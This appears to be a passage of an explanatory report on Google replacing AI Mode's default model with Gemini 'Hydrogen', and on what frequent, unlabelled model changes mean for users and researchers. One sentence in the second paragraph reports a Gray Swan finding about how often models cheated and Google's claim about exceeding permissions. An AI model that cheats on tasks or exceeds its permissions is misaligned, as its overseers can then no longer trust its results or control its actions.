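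Neither account includes measurements of these improvements in Search. Google could have published the share of multi-part questions that AI Mode answered in full, or supported the claim of "a broader range of helpful links" with the number of different sites AI Mode linked to before and after the change.

Google said that, outside Search, Hydrogen completed tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash and scored 96.7% on an internal test of honesty in agents. It also said Hydrogen was less likely to exceed its permissions, which agrees with Gray Swan's finding that it cheated much less often than 3.8 Flash. But most people using AI Mode for free had probably never used 3.8 Flash, so the speed figure doesn't show how much faster their answers became. Google's default thinking level for developers had also risen from medium on 3.5 Flash to high on Hydrogen, and AI Mode may use neither.

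### What frequent changes mean for users

Someone who asked AI Mode the same question in October and again in December probably got answers from two different models. If the second answer recommended a different hotel, the user couldn't easily tell whether the hotel's price, Google's page rankings or the model had changed.

By mid-November, AI Mode's header showed only "AI Mode" instead of the model's name, even for subscribers who had selected a particular model. Subscribers could still see the models in the menu. Patel confirmed that the change was intentional and said Google was considering how "to bring back an indicator for your selected model" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*).

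The name of the model matters when an answer is wrong and the user wants to know whether the problem has gone away, though it hardly matters for a museum's opening hours. If AI Mode gave bad medical advice in August, for example, someone would have to repeat the test in December to find out whether it still does, because the model may have changed.

### What they mean for research

Google has recently replaced AI Mode's default model about every five or six months. Collecting thousands of answers, checking them and writing up the results can easily take that long, so a study of AI Mode can be out of date by the time it appears. Once the default changes, researchers also can't run more questions on the old one in AI Mode.

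Studies that collect answers over a long period have another problem. Suppose researchers had collected the same number of answers on each day of November 2026. The first 11 days would have come from the old default and the other 19 from Hydrogen. If the old model was right 91% of the time and the new one 95% (invented figures), the study would report

(11 × 91% + 19 × 95%) ÷ 30 = 93.5%

That figure describes neither model. The researchers could split the results by date only if they knew when the change happened. If the rollout was gradual, some users would have had the new model earlier than others.

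Simply comparing October with December wouldn't isolate Hydrogen's effect either. Google had begun a core update, a broad change to how it ranks pages, on about 10 November, according to a headline beside Schwartz (2026), *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. If AI Mode linked to different sites in December, the new model might have written different searches, or the ranking systems might have returned different pages for the same searches.

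One way around this is to give several models the same page and compare what they write. DEJAN, a firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search, did this with its own home page in *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own*, published six days after Hydrogen became the default. It first asked Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon about the firm without search. In ten lists of the firm's top products, Hydrogen named none that actually exist, while Argon named two and Carbon one. Given the home page, all three described the firm in nearly the same words.

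This suggests that a change of model affects an answer most when the search finds little and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The evidence is thin, since DEJAN tested only its own brand and sells services in this field. The test also gave every model the same page, so it didn't measure the effect of query fan-out, where different models may run different searches.

The same model can answer a question differently from one run to the next. When Hydrogen described DEJAN from memory, it had a 35% chance of beginning with "an Australian" agency and a 35% chance of beginning with "an AI" agency. A researcher who asks each question only once before and once after a switch could mistake this variation for an effect of the new model. Asking each question several times before and after would show how much the answers vary without a change of model.

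Researchers also need to record the account they used. On 20 October, a subscriber who had selected Argon and a person without a subscription could have asked the same question at the same time and received answers from models a generation apart. A screenshot of the answer isn't enough to identify the model, because the header no longer names it. The date, country, language, subscription type and selected model would narrow down the possibilities, but Google can still send an easy question to Flash-Lite without telling the user.
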